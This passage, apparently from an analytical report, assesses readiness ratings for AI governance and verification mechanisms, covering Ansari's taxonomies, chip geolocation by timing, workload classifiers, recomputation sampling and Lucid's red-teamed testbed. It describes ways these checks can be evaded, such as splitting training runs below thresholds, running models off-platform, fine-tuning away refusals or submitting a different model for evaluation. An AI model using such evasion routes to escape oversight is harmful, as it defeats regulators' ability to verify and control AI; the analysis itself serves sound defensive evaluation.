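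The scale also lets funders compare very different technologies, and the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* describes this "consistent comparison" as one of the scale's purposes. GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels* notes that some organisations adapt the definitions to their own products, so the comparison isn't perfectly consistent. But a government that wants to fund chip security can still benefit a lot from knowing that one device is a sketch and another is a working prototype.

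Some steps on the readiness scale take more effort than others, so NASA separately assesses how hard it would be to reach the next level. Of two mechanisms at level 3, one might need a year of work to reach level 4 and the other ten years.

This is a good defence of the scale as a guide to spending. It doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to rely on a mechanism, and some researchers have tried to adapt the scale for that purpose. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a military AI system could reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would keep the staged milestones and add five criteria:

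- alignment, or whether the system does what its commanders intend, within the law
- justified confidence, or whether the test results are good enough to trust it
- governance, which covers oversight, updates and accountability
- data readiness, or whether the training and test data suit the mission
- human readiness, or whether operators understand the system and know when to overrule it

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each, so excellent data could not make up for untrained operators.

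Justified confidence is the closest of the five criteria to a safety claim. To apply it, decision-makers consider, for example, whether a 5% error rate is acceptable for what the system does. The other criteria are harder to define precisely. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system could pass on alignment if "extensive testing" shows no violation of certain constraints, but even 300 clean independent tests would not rule out violations in 1% of cases. Under governance, they ask whether the programme has a fallback or kill switch, but somebody also needs to check that it works.

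Browne and Bailey also recommend red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. This is probably the most important test for a governance mechanism, whereas it is one test among many for a weapon or a decision aid, because the people using those systems want them to work.

### Two definitions of "currently deployable"

Ansari has applied readiness ratings to AI governance more systematically than anyone else covered here. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms, such as on-chip meters and chip registries. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, published in September, rates 20 more that apply at inference, when people use a finished model. Both taxonomies have the same four ratings, and the September paper calls the two scales identical. Their definitions differ:

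| Rating | Hardware taxonomy | Inference taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | NASA levels 7–9: a functional prototype or production system exists | A major provider has a commercial "substrate" in production use |
| Near-term | Levels 4–6: needs engineering but no fundamental research | The substrate exists but needs integration or scaling up (about 2–3 years) |
| Requires R&D | Levels 2–3: plausible, but no working prototype | Foundational research exists, but key components are missing (about 5–10 years) |
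| Speculative | Level 1: a concept with no clear route to implementation | An academic concept with no production-stage implementation |

A substrate is an existing product or feature that a governance mechanism could build on. For example, AI companies count the tokens (small pieces of text) in every request so they can bill for them. A regulator could use the same counts to track heavy users.

A prototype of the mechanism meets the hardware definition, even if nobody sells it. The inference definition requires that somebody be running a commercial product, but that product can be much less than the full mechanism.

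The difference matters for customer identity checks. The hardware taxonomy rates them as near-term, because providers would have to coordinate to stop a rejected customer from going to another provider. The inference taxonomy rates "authenticated account identity and request tracing" as currently deployable, and explains that this falls short of the full identity checks that financial regulators require. Both ratings are reasonable, but a reader comparing the two tables might think that identity checks had advanced a level in five months. The hardware paper's discussion adds to the confusion by listing identity checks as currently deployable.

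The two papers also use "off-switch" to mean different things. At inference, it mainly means a provider slowing, suspending or ending a customer's access, which providers already do. In hardware, it means circuits that disable a chip unless someone keeps renewing its authorisation, and Ansari rates these as requiring R&D. A policymaker who reads that off-switches are "currently deployable" needs to know which kind the claim covers.

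### Fifteen deployable mechanisms and a capable state

Ansari rates 15 of the 20 inference mechanisms as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring R&D and one as speculative. The 15 include token counts, rate limits, output filters and sandboxes that contain an AI agent's actions. The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documentation.

Ansari then considers whom each mechanism would work against. The adversary can be the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends requests, or a fine-tuner who retrains it. Each can have low, medium or high capability, which makes 12 adversaries. These are the results for four of them:

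| Adversary | Mechanisms that Ansari rates as adequate |
|---|---|
| User with low capability | 13 of 20 |
| User with medium capability | 6 of 20 |
| User with high capability | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer with high capability, such as a state | 0 of 20 |

The result is zero because most of these mechanisms are part of a company's platform, and a state can run a model on its own computers. The company's filters, logs and quotas don't apply there. The payment gate would be equally useless if the agent had its own account at another bank.

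Three mechanisms get a "partial" rating against such a state, and even these ratings may be too high. The first is attestation, in which a protected area of a chip confirms which model it is running, but Ansari's rating assumes a product that the four companies don't yet offer for inference. The second is rate limits. That rating assumes a state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough chips might not need one. The third, cryptographic signing of an agent's tool calls, seems the best supported, because a state would have to compromise the company's signing keys to forge a signature.

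The fine-tuner is also difficult to stop because retraining can keep a model from refusing harmful requests. Ansari therefore rates output filtering as inadequate against a fine-tuner with medium or high capability, but deliberately excludes controls outside the model from this rating. A separate filter or an account suspension can still work if the provider controls the platform.

The count of 15 can therefore help a regulator learn which rules companies could start following soon, but it is not evidence that 15 mechanisms could enforce a treaty.

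### The second rater

Ansari assigned all the ratings, then asked an engineer who had not worked on the paper to re-rate seven randomly chosen inference mechanisms. The two agreed on five. The engineer rated the other two, tool-call signing and monitoring a model's written reasoning, as "near-term", while Ansari had rated them "currently deployable".

Cohen's kappa measures how much better two raters agree than they would by chance. The observed agreement was 5/7, or 0.714. Ansari had rated five of the seven mechanisms as deployable, one as near-term and one as requiring R&D, while the second rater's totals were three, three and one. Two people who assigned ratings at random in those proportions would agree 38.8% of the time, so:

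$$\kappa = \frac{0.714 - 0.388}{1 - 0.388} \approx 0.53$$

By a common rule of thumb, this is "moderate" agreement. Ansari's main figure is a weighted kappa of 0.74, or "substantial" agreement. Weighting treats a one-step disagreement as much less serious than a disagreement of two or three steps. Ansari chose the weighted version before comparing the ratings, which is good practice, and also reports the unweighted figure.

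Ansari warns against reading much into either number. With only seven mechanisms, one changed rating would move the weighted kappa by about 0.13. Kappa is also unstable when most ratings fall in one category, as Ansari's did.

The sample included five mechanisms that Ansari had rated as deployable, and the second rater agreed on only three. If the second rater is right about the other two, the number of deployable mechanisms falls from 15 to 13. Nobody else has checked the remaining ten. Ansari kept the original ratings because the plan required a revision only for disagreements of more than one step.

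The second rater also worked from Ansari's descriptions of the mechanisms, so the check measures how consistently two people apply the scale to the same descriptions, but not whether the descriptions are accurate. Ansari confirmed each feature by searching the companies' documentation for keywords, without reading all of it (Amazon's guide alone has about 4,800 pages). Nobody rechecked the ratings against the 12 adversaries.

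The ratings can also go out of date quickly. They reflect the companies' documentation in May 2026, and OpenAI's Evals platform, one of the products behind the rating for evaluation reports, was due to shut down on 30 November.

### Routing records and chip location

Suppose two countries agree that a certain model may run only on their own territory. Ansari rates "distributed-inference monitoring", which tracks where a provider serves requests, as currently deployable. Anthropic, for example, lets customers choose whether their requests are processed only in the US or anywhere, and Amazon keeps logs for each region.

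These records show where the provider admitted a request and where it sent it. As Ansari points out, they do not measure the location of the chip that did the work. For an honest provider, the recorded destination will normally match the chip's location. An inspector who doubts the provider's honesty can't use the provider's own routing record to confirm that location.

The hardware taxonomy includes a more direct method. A trusted "landmark" server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time *t* and the speed of light is *c*, the distance to the chip is at most:

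$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method assumes that the key used to answer the challenge has never left the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term.

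The mechanism with the lower rating thus provides better evidence of location. Yet the inference taxonomy lists regional monitoring as one of five main tools for international agreements, while rating it inadequate against a state that deploys the model itself. Routing records could help countries that already trust each other's providers, but would be a poor basis for an agreement between rivals.

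### Evaluation reports

An evaluation report records the model tested, the method and the result. Ansari rates these reports as currently deployable because several cloud companies sell tools that produce them. None of the companies cryptographically signs the results, and the reports are only as reliable as the developer who writes them.

Ansari therefore rates this mechanism as currently deployable for descriptive reports, but as requiring R&D for results that an outsider can verify. It counts once, as deployable, in the total of 15.

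The paper later drops this distinction. Its section on international agreements calls the same mechanism "capability-evaluation attestation" and recommends it because a treaty would need claims that third parties can verify, but nobody yet sells a version that provides them.

Ansari also rates evaluation reports as adequate against fine-tuners at every level of capability, because a new evaluation should reveal that the model has changed. But Ansari flags this rating for reconsideration, acknowledging that a fine-tuner could skip the evaluation, submit a different model or publish only the good results. An independent evaluator who chose the tests and confirmed the model's identity would prevent much of this, as an accredited laboratory does for cryptographic modules.

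### Workload classification

A cloud provider can often tell what kind of job a customer is running without looking at the customer's data. Training a large AI model tends to produce a distinctive pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

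The hardware taxonomy rates workload classification as currently deployable in cooperative environments and near-term where users may try to evade it. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads. In the terms used here, their accuracy is tested for cooperative users, but their resistance to evasion is only specified. The hardware paper later lists workload classification among the mechanisms a domestic regulator could use now, without limiting it to cooperative environments.

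Even with cooperative users, false alarms can outnumber correct flags if training runs are rare, as happened with the grader of the payment agent's transcripts. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of job, it correctly flags 95 jobs and wrongly flags 495, so only 16% of its flags are correct. Such a classifier would be good enough to choose jobs for a closer look, but not to penalise anyone automatically.

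A regulator would also have to deal with developers who split their work. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory be divided into 58 runs, each below a reporting threshold. This is the same problem as three payments of $10,000. Even if the classifier correctly identified all 58 runs as AI training, the regulator could miss that together they exceed the threshold, particularly if the runs took place at different providers.

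### A demonstration among willing partners

Ratings based on documents can't show for certain how these mechanisms perform, so some organisations have started testing them on real systems. One trial involved Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes how they inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data to each other.

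This could solve a problem for AI audits. A developer doesn't want to hand over its training data or model, and an evaluator may not want to reveal its tests, because the developer could train the model to pass them. The demonstration relied on technologies such as confidential computing, in which a chip processes data in a protected area that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read.

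The three organisations set up the demonstration themselves, and all wanted it to work. Harack reports what they achieved but gives no measurements, such as how long it took or how much the protection slowed the computation, and doesn't mention anyone trying to break the system. The demonstration is good evidence that the process can work among willing partners. This was worth showing because people had doubted that an audit could protect both sides' secrets at once.

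Harack goes further and says that the approach "could be applied at scale today". This is a prediction, mainly about work of low or medium sensitivity, such as audits of commercial models. He is much more cautious about state secrets, because companies didn't design confidential computing to withstand a determined attack by a great power. In a hardware taxonomy, Ansari is more cautious still and rates the use of protected chips to verify AI workloads for governance as requiring R&D, partly because training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips.

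### Amodo's recomputation pilot

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot to check whether a data centre is doing the work it has declared. In recomputation, a device copies the data that enter and leave a group of AI chips. A verifier later reruns a sample of the work on other machines and compares the results. If the data centre secretly ran a different model, some of the outputs should not match.

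The appeal of this method is that a small random sample can catch a large amount of cheating. If the verifier rechecks a share *s* of all requests and the company cheats on *k* of them, the probability of checking at least one dishonest request is:

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

If a verifier rechecks 1% of requests, a company that cheats on 300 requests has a 95% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. This assumes that the device records everything and that the company can't predict the sample. To catch the cheating, the comparison must also detect the false result, which is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results when it runs the same request again. If the comparison wrongly flagged one request in 1,000, a verifier who rechecked 10,000 requests a day would get about ten false alarms a day.

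A pilot could measure all of this on real equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the pilot will use a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It names no outside tester or measure of success, and it reports no results. For now, it shows that a firm is building the system, whose accuracy has been specified but not yet measured.

### Lucid's testbed and its red team

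The startup Lucid Computing has published a much more detailed plan. It is setting up a testbed at a government-funded research institute in Europe, on two servers with eight H100 chips each. The servers will run the institute's ordinary work while Lucid's equipment checks claims about where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded.

For example, an operator might declare that the servers only ran a certain model and did no training. Lucid's equipment would check this declaration against measured power use, network traffic and signed statements from the chips. Using several sources should make cheating harder, because a false declaration would have to match all of them.

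The most important part of the plan in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* is that the institute has authority over the red team that will try to defeat the system. Lucid builds the equipment and fixes the faults, but it doesn't see the test plan in advance. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on publication rules that require them to report negative results too. Separating the testers from the builders avoids the main weakness of a self-test suite, because the people who design the attacks don't share the builders' assumptions or their interest in a pass.

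Lucid has set four targets for the 18-month project:

- estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%
- detect an unauthorised change in the chips' location
- detect network traffic above the approved limits
- fix every serious vulnerability that the tests reveal

The first target is specific enough to check, and a regulator could use it. To be sure that a training run stayed below $10^{25}$ operations, the regulator would require an estimate below $0.9 \times 10^{25}$. But Lucid will measure the error against benchmarks, so the red team's attempts to falsify the power data will matter at least as much as the measured error. The two detection targets have no numbers. Although a few successes prove little by the rule of three, a system that detected one change of location in one trial could arguably meet the target.

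The system would meet the last target automatically if the red team found nothing, because there would be nothing to fix. A clean result would be convincing only if the institute also published what the team tried, how long it had and how much access it got. Even then, nobody could turn the result into a failure rate, because the team chooses its attacks rather than drawing them at random from future ones.

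Lucid says this is not a system for verifying treaties. It acknowledges that sixteen chips are far fewer than a leading developer uses, that nobody has worked out how to scale the system to 100,000 chips, and that it can't detect computers their owner hasn't declared.

Amodo describes the testbed as already operating, while Lucid's undated announcement gives no results and presents the project as just starting. A successful attack may be the most useful result, because it would give engineers a specific fault to fix before anyone relies on the system.
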